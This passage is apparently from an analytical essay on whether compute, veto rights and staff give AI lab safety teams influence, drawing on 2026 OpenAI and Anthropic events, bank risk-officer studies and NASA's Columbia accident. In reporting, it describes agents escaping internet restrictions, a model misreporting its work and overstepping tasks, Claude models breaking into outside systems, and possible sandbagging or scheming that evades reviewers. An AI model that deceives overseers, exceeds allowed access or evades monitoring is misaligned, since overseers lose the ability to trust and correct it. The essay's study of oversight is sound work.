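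OpenAI had two separate reasons to stop. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately suspended research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job which could resume. The second was the preliminary evidence on 7 August that Astra might be a Critical model. Forlini writes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached that threshold, so that it had time to work out further safeguards.

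A safety team could have used that commitment, because once OpenAI had classified Astra as possibly Critical, anyone who wanted to keep training without new safeguards had to argue against the company's written policy. A team with enough compute and early access to the model could produce the evidence for that classification, even if it had no right to stop a training run. Management could still have rejected the evidence or waited for something firmer than a preliminary result.

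It is hard to tell how much the written commitment contributed. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that the incident showed how urgent they were. Executives facing a public scandal had good reason to pause training even if nobody on the safety team had asked. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks ended, which is better evidence of restraint because the most urgent repairs were presumably complete by then.

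OpenAI's new monitoring system gives safety staff a clearer right. If staff can't tell within 30 minutes whether an alarm is false, the run is paused, and nobody needs to persuade an executive first. In the table of rights above, this combines a right to check with a right to carry out. It applies to one run at a time, and safety staff share it with security and research staff. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say who decides when a paused run may resume, and that person could undo the pause within the hour.

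In September OpenAI again stopped training its most powerful models, after an agent found a loophole in the restrictions on its internet access and queried a public chatbot, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The incident was much smaller than the break-in, so the company may have become more willing to stop training.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September, about a month after concluding that Astra models might have Critical hacking abilities. The framework didn't forbid this, since a Critical rating requires OpenAI to reduce the risks sufficiently and its leadership judges what is sufficient. The release doesn't show whether the safety team was satisfied with the new safeguards or objected and was overruled. Under the published rules, the team couldn't have forced a delay without the support of management or the board.

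By contrast, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September after its researchers found problems in internal tests. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it continued tasks beyond what they had asked for, occasionally using outside tools when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

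This is the best evidence among the 2026 cases that safety staff changed a release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised. GPT-6.1 wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs on its own, so the company gave up real improvements. But a model that misreports its work and ignores its instructions is also a poor product, and a product manager might have cancelled it for that reason. Jain's public explanation of the decision doesn't establish that Jain could have made it alone.

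The published rules also applied differently to the two models. OpenAI had treated the line that produced GPT-6 as Critical, the highest level in its framework, and released the model. The faults it reported in GPT-6.1 were dishonesty and overstepping, which are alignment problems, not dangerous capabilities. A team whose formal rights covered only the framework's capability thresholds would have had little formal basis for opposing GPT-6.1 and would have had to persuade the people in charge.

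### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the 30 November announcement that included the 14-day rule, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

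Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

Amodei's figure concerns Anthropic's position in a race, while the forecasters' figure concerns when AI becomes dangerous. The gap between them exists because Anthropic delayed one run and didn't stop its other research. Staff and agents can keep testing ideas on smaller models during the delay, so the run that starts in January may use better methods than one that started in November would have. If final training runs take a minority of research compute at Anthropic, as Denain and Wu estimate for three other companies, most of the lab's chips would be doing other work anyway.

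This means that a safety team's right to delay a training run slows progress less than the length of the delay suggests. The delay may be more useful as time to prepare. Six weeks of security work before pretraining could prevent a theft that no later measure could reverse, and the forecasters' estimate of two to three days doesn't include that benefit.

The safety team could not have forced the delay by refusing to approve the run. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions, so an officer who thought the security inadequate could presumably have refused. Nothing Anthropic has published indicates that the officer threatened to, and the company did not present the delay as required by its policy. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, and this appears to be such a case. The "we" in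 Amodei's account might mean the chief executive or the executives together, or the decision might have begun with the safety team before everyone accepted it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The piece is scathing about the company's motives but accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

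### Models that stay inside the lab

A veto over releases gives a team power only over models that the lab wants to release. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only internally. Some think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

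Suppose the invented lab trains six strong models a year and plans to release two. Team C can veto only those two releases, and they are probably not the two most capable models. If the team vetoes one, the lab can still use that model for its own research, over which the team has no authority. The veto makes the public safer from misuse, but it doesn't protect researchers who rely on the model from being deceived by it.

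A lab can also profit from a model without releasing it. Mills describes a possible future in which companies keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders products in business, science and mathematics. Something similar has already happened: a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with a version of Claude that only the company's researchers could use, and the proof became public without the model being released. A rule that applies when customers get access to a model wouldn't apply to a company that sells only what the model produces.

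Secrecy also makes the safety team's own tests more important. When a lab releases a model, many outside researchers and users find its faults, and journalists write about them. If the model stays inside the lab, the team loses that information. In the example of the safety officer, the officer's chance of learning the facts falls just as the model becomes more capable, unless the lab provides more compute or lets outside evaluators in.

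The labs have some rules on internal use. The most direct is OpenAI's requirement for safeguards on Critical models, which applies whether or not the company plans a release, though management decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind said in its September 2025 framework update that it would extend safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

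Anthropic's Risk Reports cover several kinds of model, including internal models that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At the October level of agent use, the invented lab's agents could do 171,000 agent-workdays in that time (5.7 × 1,000 × 30). The obligation lets others check a decision after Anthropic has carried it out, but gives nobody the power to prevent it.

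Anthropic has a process for reviewing models before internal deployment, described in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026). Critics want stronger commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments".

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training. But some employees at frontier companies told Mills they fear executives will put profit ahead of safety.

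Extending Team C's veto to internal use would be hard because internal use grows gradually, whereas a release happens on a known date. Engineers query a model while they are still training it. A few colleagues try it, then a whole department, and eventually hundreds of agents run on it overnight with access to the lab's code. If the veto applied from the first query, the team couldn't test the model without approving it. If it applied only when all staff got access, the lab could do months of research with a small group. A workable rule might require the team's sign-off before agents use the model unattended or change the code that trains its successor, since a hidden fault could do the most damage there before anyone noticed.

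## Whether compute and authority create influence or follow from it

Lab leaders who agreed to let a safety team block internal use of a model would probably already listen to that team. This is a serious problem for the five-step argument, since a team may get compute and a veto because executives value it. Both would then be signs of influence rather than sources of it, and giving them to a team that nobody respects might change very little.

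A safety team's veto would make the most difference in a lab whose executives don't want anyone to refuse them, but those executives are the least likely to grant one. Priorities can change, though. Executives who take safety seriously in a calm year could grant a veto that still binds them when a rival pulls ahead, provided they can't easily take it back.

The objection leaves decision influence in doubt but has less force against research influence. Team A's agents do the same amount of safety research whether or not executives think well of the team.

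### Separating the two directions of cause

Suppose there are 20 labs. In ten of them, leaders take safety seriously, give the safety team 10% of research compute and act on eight of every ten warnings. In the other ten, leaders give the team 1% and act on two of every ten. A comparison of the labs would show that leaders act on more warnings from teams with more compute.

Suppose a law makes all 20 labs give their safety teams 10% of their compute. If compute explains the whole difference, the second group of labs will start acting on eight warnings in ten. If the leaders' attitude explains it, those labs will stay at two. If the labs rise to four, compute accounts for two warnings of the six-warning difference and attitude for the other four.

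Other events could also separate the two explanations.

| Event | If compute and authority create influence | If they follow from leaders' regard |
|---|---|---|
| A law gives a little-respected team 10% of compute | The lab acts on more of its warnings | The team does more research, but the lab acts on its warnings no more often |
| A respected team leader leaves and the compute stays | The team keeps its influence | The team loses influence, and probably its compute later |
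| Executives cut the compute of a team they trust | The team loses influence | Executives still take its advice |

AI labs have so far provided only fragmentary evidence on whether compute and authority create influence or follow from it. Most of the people who described the Superalignment team's shortage of compute said it got worse after the team's co-founder fell out with the chief executive, which suggests that the team's access to compute depended on its standing in the lab.

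A lab could test this better with its own records by comparing safety projects just above and just below the cut-off in a ranking like the one OpenAI uses to allocate compute. These projects are presumably about equally well regarded, so if the ones that got compute went on to change more decisions, the compute was probably the reason. Until a lab publishes such a comparison, the best evidence comes from older kinds of organisation.

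### Power and money in a university

Pfeffer and Salancik (1974) studied how one university divided its budget among departments. They measured each department's power by interviewing department heads and by checking in archives how well it was represented on major committees. The measures agreed well enough that Pfeffer and Salancik thought researchers could learn about an organisation's politics from committee records, without interviews.

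A department might get more money simply because it teaches more students or has a better reputation. Pfeffer and Salancik therefore controlled for each department's workload, national rank and number of faculty. Power was still significantly related to a department's share of the budget, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain the relationship, though it could still be small. They also compared resources with workload over time and found that the more powerful a department was, the less its resources depended on its workload and on student demand for its courses.

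If labs work the same way, a powerful pretraining team could keep its chips through a slow quarter while a weak safety team had to justify every request. Resources went to departments that already had power, which supports the objection as it applies to compute.

The study supports the objection much less strongly for authority, because a seat on a major committee is itself a decision right. If members of a budget committee steer money towards their own departments, authority leads to resources, and a safety team short of compute should try to get a seat on whichever body allocates it. The study was also correlational, so some departments may have used generous budgets to win prestige and then seats.

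Politics probably affects how resources are allocated more when they are scarce. Hills and Mahoney (1978, *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*) found that bargaining between coalitions was easiest to see in a university's budget when resources were relatively scarce. Compute is scarce at AI labs too, and executives can reassign it within a quarter, whereas a university can't easily move tenured professors from physics to history. A safety team that loses standing could therefore lose its resources much sooner than a university department would.

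Power and resources may also reinforce each other. *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes* quotes a later remark by Salancik and Pfeffer that units use power "to enhance their own survival", and proposes a model in which power perpetuates itself through resource allocation. If so, how strongly one produces the other matters more than which came first.

Suppose a lab gives its safety team one extra percentage point of compute for a year, and the results impress executives enough that they give it k extra points the next year. Those earn k² points the year after, and so on. If k is below 1, the total over all years is

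1 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.3, the original point leads to about 1.4 point-years of compute in total, little more than a one-off gift. If k is 0.8, the total is five, and most of the benefit comes from the standing that the first year's results earned. So compute can create influence even for a team that starts with none, but only if executives find the results useful. Shah and Greenblatt disagreed about whether executives at a careless company would.

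### Being hard to replace

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) traces power to the division of labour rather than to individuals. According to the theory, an organisation is made up of units that depend on one another, and a unit gains power by coping with uncertainty that others can't handle, being central to their work, and being hard to replace.

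The unit has to cope with the uncertainty. A safety team solves a problem for executives if it can tell them whether a new model will deceive customers, but adds to their problems if it can report only that nobody knows. The uncertainty also has to matter to other people in the lab. After the break-in at Hugging Face, whether agents could run safely began to matter to everyone whose research was on hold.

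Centrality depends on how many other units need the team's work and how quickly they would have to stop without it. A lab that requires the safety team's sign-off on releases makes the team central, because no release can go ahead until the team has finished its work. By this theory, formal authority can create power even for a team that executives don't much like. Compute has no such direct effect, since a team can use it to produce a lot of research that no other unit needs.

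Agents change the third condition because they do nearly all of Team A's research but only about a quarter of Team B's. If executives dismissed Team A's ten people and gave their chips to another team, safety research would lose only about 3% of Team A's output, provided the agents worked equally well for the other team. Doing the same to Team B would lose 76% of its output. Team A does more than twice as much research as Team B, but by this measure it is far easier to replace. The loss from dismissing Team A would be larger if its ten people knew which questions to ask and their successors didn't.

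A safety team's research influence can grow while its bargaining power shrinks. The same agents also make capabilities researchers easier to replace, so the safety team may not lose power relative to them. The executives who divide the compute gain power, because every team needs them more and employees' collective action threatens them less.

The theory has only partial support. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities to compare it with a modified version, in which the link between power and conditions such as these depends on how far a unit controls what others need. The study found partial support. Hickson and colleagues wrote about organisations in which people did the work, and a lab where agents do much of it may be different. Executives could give Team A's chips to another team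 in an afternoon, but they might not know for months whether the new team was any good.

### Risk officers at American banks

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like that of a lab's safety lead. The risk officer is supposed to restrain traders and executives, who can earn large bonuses from risks that pay off for years before they cause a disaster. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examined whether banks with stronger and more independent risk management took fewer such risks.

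They collected information from company filings for 1994 to 2009 on 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. From this they built an index with six parts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives;
- the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay;
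- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli took the weights from a statistical method that finds the combination capturing the most variation among the six, so they didn't have to choose the weights themselves. The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample.

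Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in the financial crisis. A score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks) went with 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli advise being very cautious about the size of these crisis estimates. They also saw an apparent link between higher scores and smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities, but it disappeared when they allowed more flexibly for bank size.

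Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a similar rise in the index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year in a comparison that included differences between banks, and with 13.2% lower tail risk in a comparison of each bank only with itself over time. For an average bank, a 13.2% reduction would lower the loss on a typical very bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

Ellul and Yerramilli considered reverse causation, since a cautious bank might take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, even if the officer made no difference. They looked for signs of this in what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks chose their controls to suit their risks, those with the worst losses should have strengthened their controls the most. They didn't, and their controls remained weaker than other banks' for the following decade. This fits the idea that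 a bank's culture determines both its risks and its controls, so on this point the evidence favours the objection that a powerful risk officer may not be what reduces risk.

Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a constant culture, but not of a changing one. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from the average change in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size. If those banks strengthened their controls, the bank probably came under similar pressure to do so, but its peers' changes shouldn't directly affect how risky its own shares were years later. A higher predicted index also went with lower tail risk from 2001 onwards. The link held in a further test that accounted for each bank's tail risk in the previous two years, in case past losses had led to both stronger controls and lower risk.

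The peer comparison is clever but not conclusive. Banks of similar size have similar businesses and supervisors, so whatever led the peers to strengthen their controls might also have reduced a bank's risk in some other way. The peers' changes also predicted a bank's own index only moderately well in the tests covering 2001 to 2010. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that controls reduce risk and that changes in a bank's appetite for risk affect both, but they say the two effects are very difficult to separate. They conclude only that appetite can't be the entire explanation.

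The index measures standing as well as authority, which is the main difficulty in applying it to an AI lab. An officer who is among the five best-paid people in a bank probably has the chief executive's respect. Even if the qualities the index measures do reduce risk, that wouldn't show what happens when a lab gives formal powers to someone without standing. The index also leaves out the risk department's budget, so it offers no evidence about compute.

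Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated mainly with a better-paid officer. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure alone was significantly linked to tail risk. If the crisis result carries over to AI labs, a lab may need board members who understand AI and meet frequently as much as it needs a senior safety officer. This inference is tentative because a bank's share price reflects its risks every day, and nobody has a comparable measure for the handful of frontier labs.

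### When the law requires a risk officer

A change in US law comes closer to giving authority to people without standing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the regulations under it required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Banks that had neither in 2010 presumably saw little need for them.

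*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law had forced to create a risk committee with banks that were subject to the same rules but already complied. It measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, but it fell no further in the banks that had been forced to create a committee. A separate comparison of banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold also found no significant effect.

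Banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer seemed to become riskier than the comparison group, by about 23% of the typical level. That result is fragile because only four banks had to appoint one, and the effect was no longer significant when Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009. Even the test of risk committees covered only 14 banks that had to change.

They suggest that banks may have created the posts without giving them any power, or that closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more, leaving the average about the same. They don't claim that a risk committee is useless to a bank that freely chooses one.

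This is the best evidence here for the view that authority without standing achieves little, but it tests a weak form of authority. The requirements covered matters such as who sat on the committee, how often it met and who the officer reported to, but not a veto over trades or a budget for investigating them. A law that made every AI lab appoint a safety officer might have equally little effect. Also giving the officer 10% of research compute and requiring the officer's sign-off would be a much larger change.

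The details of the role may matter more than its existence. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008, though having a risk committee made no difference. They also cite Hines and Peters, who concluded that even the risk committees that financial institutions formed voluntarily were largely symbolic.

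Appointing a risk officer could even increase risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) notes that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century and then greatly expanded their use of new and untested derivatives. The paper suggests that the officers favoured these derivatives because they aimed to maximise returns for a given level of risk. According to the University of Toronto, Pernell also thinks the appointments may have made other managers less careful by signalling that someone else was handling risk.

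A safety team could gain standing and authority in an AI lab without making the lab any safer. A safety lead who earned that standing by helping products ship faster might come to judge the team's work by how many releases it made possible. Capabilities staff might also test less carefully if they expected the safety team to catch their mistakes.

### NASA's safety staff

During the space shuttle Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

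NASA's safety office had some formal authority because it signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, much as a lab's safety team might sign off a release. But the shuttle's safety organisations depended largely on the shuttle programme for their money. Each programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so its budget affected how much checking it received. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at important points in the safety process, so in effect he had to independently assess his own work.

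The safety staff also couldn't do detailed analyses independently. The board wrote that these staff had to choose between rubber-stamping the programme's decisions and arguing in meetings where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". During Columbia's last flight, the engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove there was a danger without the images that might have shown it, and the safety staff on the relevant teams were largely silent.

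Much like the officer who has a veto but can't run any tests, people who could withhold a signature gained little from that right because they relied on the shuttle programme for both money and facts. The board therefore recommended independent funding together with independent authority. It wanted a new engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters, that would set technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

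The board supported this with examples of organisations that separate safety from cost and schedule. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The US Air Force paid an independent company to verify that its rockets were ready for launch, and 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. These comparisons have the same weakness as the comparison of labs in the invented example. An organisation that takes safety seriously enough to fund independent checks is probably careful in many other ways, and the board chose these organisations because they had good records.

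NASA's history also supports the objection. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give its head direct authority, and safety work still relied on the programmes and centres for money. In 1990 government auditors recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. Outsiders knew for 17 years what was wrong, but the people who could have given the safety staff money and authority didn't value independent checks enough to do it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected resistance to its own proposals too.

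BTW Media reports that NASA responded to the second accident by reforming how managers ran missions and creating an independent engineering capacity, and that it flew the shuttle Discovery in July 2005. An independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. That count is a poor measure of how independent the safety staff had become, because many of the board's other recommendations were longer-term.

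Discovery also shed a large piece of foam, from a different part of the tank. NASA stopped flights again and redesigned the tank before the next one. In 2002, foam had struck another part of the shuttle's launch system, and managers had flown the next mission without a good explanation of why it came off. NASA had plainly become more willing to stop flying. The new engineering authority may have helped, but the memory of seven deaths would have too, and no one can separate their effects.

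The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia and retired in 2011 without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 missions, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing another 22 without a loss even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

The safety system depended on the programme's money, but the board also listed chronic understaffing among the system's weaknesses. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. NASA's experience therefore doesn't show that independent funding and authority could have made up for a shortage of people.

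An AI lab's safety team is in much the same position as NASA's safety staff if its compute depends on the executives who want a release. Having its own compute could do more for such a team than money would have done at NASA. NASA's engineers needed pictures from cameras that other people controlled, and independent funding alone wouldn't have provided them. A lab's safety team with its own chips and the model's weights can test the model without asking anyone. If the test shows a clear fault, the evidence may persuade executives who had no particular respect for the team.

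That route to influence requires evidence that is hard to dismiss. The investigation board tested how well the wing's panels withstood a foam strike, a test the safety staff should have had the authority to run before the accident. Many faults in AI models are harder to demonstrate than a hole in a wing, and if a team lacks standing, executives may interpret an ambiguous result in favour of release.

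A lab is at a disadvantage because it moves faster than NASA did. Foam struck shuttles for 22 years before it destroyed one, and NASA then spent about two and a half years preparing to fly again. A lab that took that long to reorganise would train about 20 more models in the meantime, at the rate Anthropic finished internal models between July and October 2026.

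## What a larger human staff still provides

Besides doing research, people check what agents produce, persuade other teams to cooperate, refuse to take part in things they think are wrong, and tell outsiders what they have seen. The output formula includes only the research. By that formula, at the August level of agent use, ten more people would double Team A's staff but raise its output by only 3%, from 320 workdays a day to 330.

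### Checking agents' work

Suppose one person can properly review five agent-workdays a day. If Team A's ten people do nothing but review, they can check 50 of their agents' 310 workdays. Team B has 31 agent-workdays, which about six of its people can check while the other 94 do their own research. If unchecked agent work doesn't count, Team B produces about 125 workdays a day and Team A produces 50. The table shows how this changes with the speed of review.

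| Agent-workdays one person can check in a day | Team A's checked output | Team B's checked output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 125 |
| 10 | 100 | 128 |
| 15 | 150 | 129 |
| 31 | 310 | 130 |

Team A needs a review speed of about 13 to match Team B. At a speed of five, more agents don't help Team A. At the October level of agent use, it would have 570 agent-workdays and still check only 50, while Team B's checked output would rise to about 146.

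The speed of review depends on the kind of research. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. In "number-go-up" work, the reviewer only has to check whether a clear measurement improved, such as the running time of a training script. In "normal science", the reviewer judges whether an experiment supports its conclusion and what else the hypothesis predicts, which people have a good record of doing. In conceptual research, experiments and proofs can't settle the question, so reviewers have to think it through. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

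Capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up work. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, but some of it is conceptual. An argument about whether a model that behaves well in tests will still behave well once it is more capable than its testers is probably of that kind. (Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a move announced by Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.)

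A shortage of reviewers may therefore hold back safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose capabilities researchers can each check 20 agent-workdays a day, because benchmarks automate most of the checking, while safety researchers can each check only five. The rest of the invented lab can then check everything its agents do. Team A's share of the lab's checked research falls from 7.8% to 1.4%, while Team B's stays at 3.2%.

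Compute can replace some of this human review. Agents can review other agents' work and pass only the most doubtful tenth to people. For Team A, that would be 31 agent-workdays a day, well within its capacity. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far such methods can go, and finds it hard to see how they would let average crowdworkers evaluate new string theory research. The reviewing agents may also share the faults of the agents they review. If GPT-6 Astra does poorer work on safety tasks without reporting it, a second copy might review safety research just as badly.

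Random checks also help a small staff oversee more work. If agents spoil 2% of their work on purpose, Team A gets about six spoiled agent-workdays a day. Its reviewers, reading 50 at random, have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one spoiled workday on any given day, and a better than 99% chance over a five-day week. That is enough to discover that the agents can't be trusted, provided the reviewers recognise spoiled work when they read it, but not to identify which of the other 260 results each day are wrong. Carlsmith also warns that a scheming model, one that secretly works against its developers, might withhold good research, which no one can detect just by reading what the model hands in.

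Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. The essay proposes automating the easily checked research first, then using it to improve methods for checking the rest. It also points out that the agents needn't wait for people, who can evaluate work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem. At Team A, though, five-sixths of the work would go ahead without anyone reading it.

Good reviewers may be harder to add than chips. Alignment is a young field, and Carlsmith notes that it has few experts to give the feedback that would help labs train agents to do alignment research. Hiring alone won't fix this, because 90 more people who can't judge a conceptual argument would not speed up the review of conceptual research.

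### Getting other teams to cooperate

In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, Rohin Shah objected that almost every useful safety measure makes someone else's work harder. Zac Hatfield-Dodds agreed, explaining that people get a system to the point where it only just works and then move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Another commenter thought Shah was relying too much on experience at Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies.

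Suppose a safety team wants every group that runs reinforcement learning to record each action its agents take. The groups have to change their code, perhaps accept slower runs, and fix whatever breaks. The safety team's own agents can do much of this work by writing the new code and making the repairs, but they can't make a group leader accept the risk in the week before a deadline. A safety researcher who sits with the group and fixed one of its bugs last month has a better chance of persuading the leader.

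Staff who work alongside other teams also pick up information from them. Shah argued that information flows poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, and that safety measures are disruptive partly because staff have to pester colleagues for it. If the invented lab has 50 research groups, Team B can place two people in each, while Team A can place one person in each of only ten groups.

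Agents would be better than people at finding problems that leave a written record. They can read every log and code change the lab lets them see, and might have discovered much earlier than any employee did that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes on a message board. But they can't read what nobody has written down, such as a group leader's plan to skip a test or a researcher's worry about a result that seems too uncertain to report.

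Executives sometimes act on a warning because they trust the people who give it. In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team told Dario Amodei that the model might help users make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, Amodei told staff to take the time they needed for rigorous testing, even though he was under competitive pressure and was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

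The team had only a suspicion when it asked to delay the release, but Amodei trusted it enough to give it time to run the tests. The team then needed access to the model, and presumably compute, to settle the question. This is good evidence that people can influence a release when leaders listen to them, but it gives little support for having a large staff, because two or three trusted people might have been enough.

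Safety staff may also lose their place among other teams. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested that a company could decide that people worried about misalignment always cause trouble and stop hiring them. The commenter also imagined a "company-inside-the-company", in which automation allows a small trusted group to carry out a secret project. A safety team of any size, even with colleagues all over the lab, would then have no one involved in the important work.

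### Why a lab with plenty of agents still moves people

OpenAI and Anthropic have both put many more than ten people on safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people worked on safety at the company (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). The groups he described include alignment researchers, people who build guardrails and evaluations, investigators, the team that writes the specification for how models should behave, and the Preparedness team, which OpenAI later dissolved. Agents probably speed up some of this work far more than the rest.

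Anthropic has moved staff from other work to safety and security at least twice. In August 2026 it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. In November it was moving more than 100 technical employees, including some senior team leaders, to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of others had already moved, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) puts Anthropic's staff at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025. If it has not shrunk since, the 100 or so people are at most about 4% of its staff.

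In the invented lab, moving 100 researchers to Team A would add as many workdays of safety research as giving the team 3.2 more percentage points of compute at the August level of agent use. Anthropic's decision can't have added as much safety research per person moved, because many of them went to security and safeguards. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, describes them as joining the company's safety team, which makes the change sound more like an expansion of safety research than it was.

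Anthropic's agents already led about a quarter of its AI research and development. The company also moved 150 engineers, probably in part because it had stopped trusting its models with some of the work. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes this diagnosis and also reports the engineers' move. The diagnosis gives Anthropic good reason to want people in charge of containing its models.

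The people who moved also knew the systems that needed changing. Anthropic was improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data, and Amodei had written that faulty training environments had partly caused incidents at the company. Someone who built those environments knows which shortcuts are in them and whom to ask about the rest. Placing safety staff in other teams brings the same advantage, except that here the experts moved into safety work.

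AI also creates some of this work. Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI was uncovering vulnerabilities on this scale across the industry. Agents can fix many of these vulnerabilities, but someone has to decide which fixes could break a system that others depend on.

Less flattering reasons may also have played a part in the decision to move staff. The delay to pretraining left some people with less urgent work, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was using the extra six weeks partly to move staff. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, and the number of people moved is easier to announce than an improvement in alignment. Even so, pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers are expensive,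 which makes it less likely that the move was only for show.

### Letters and resignations

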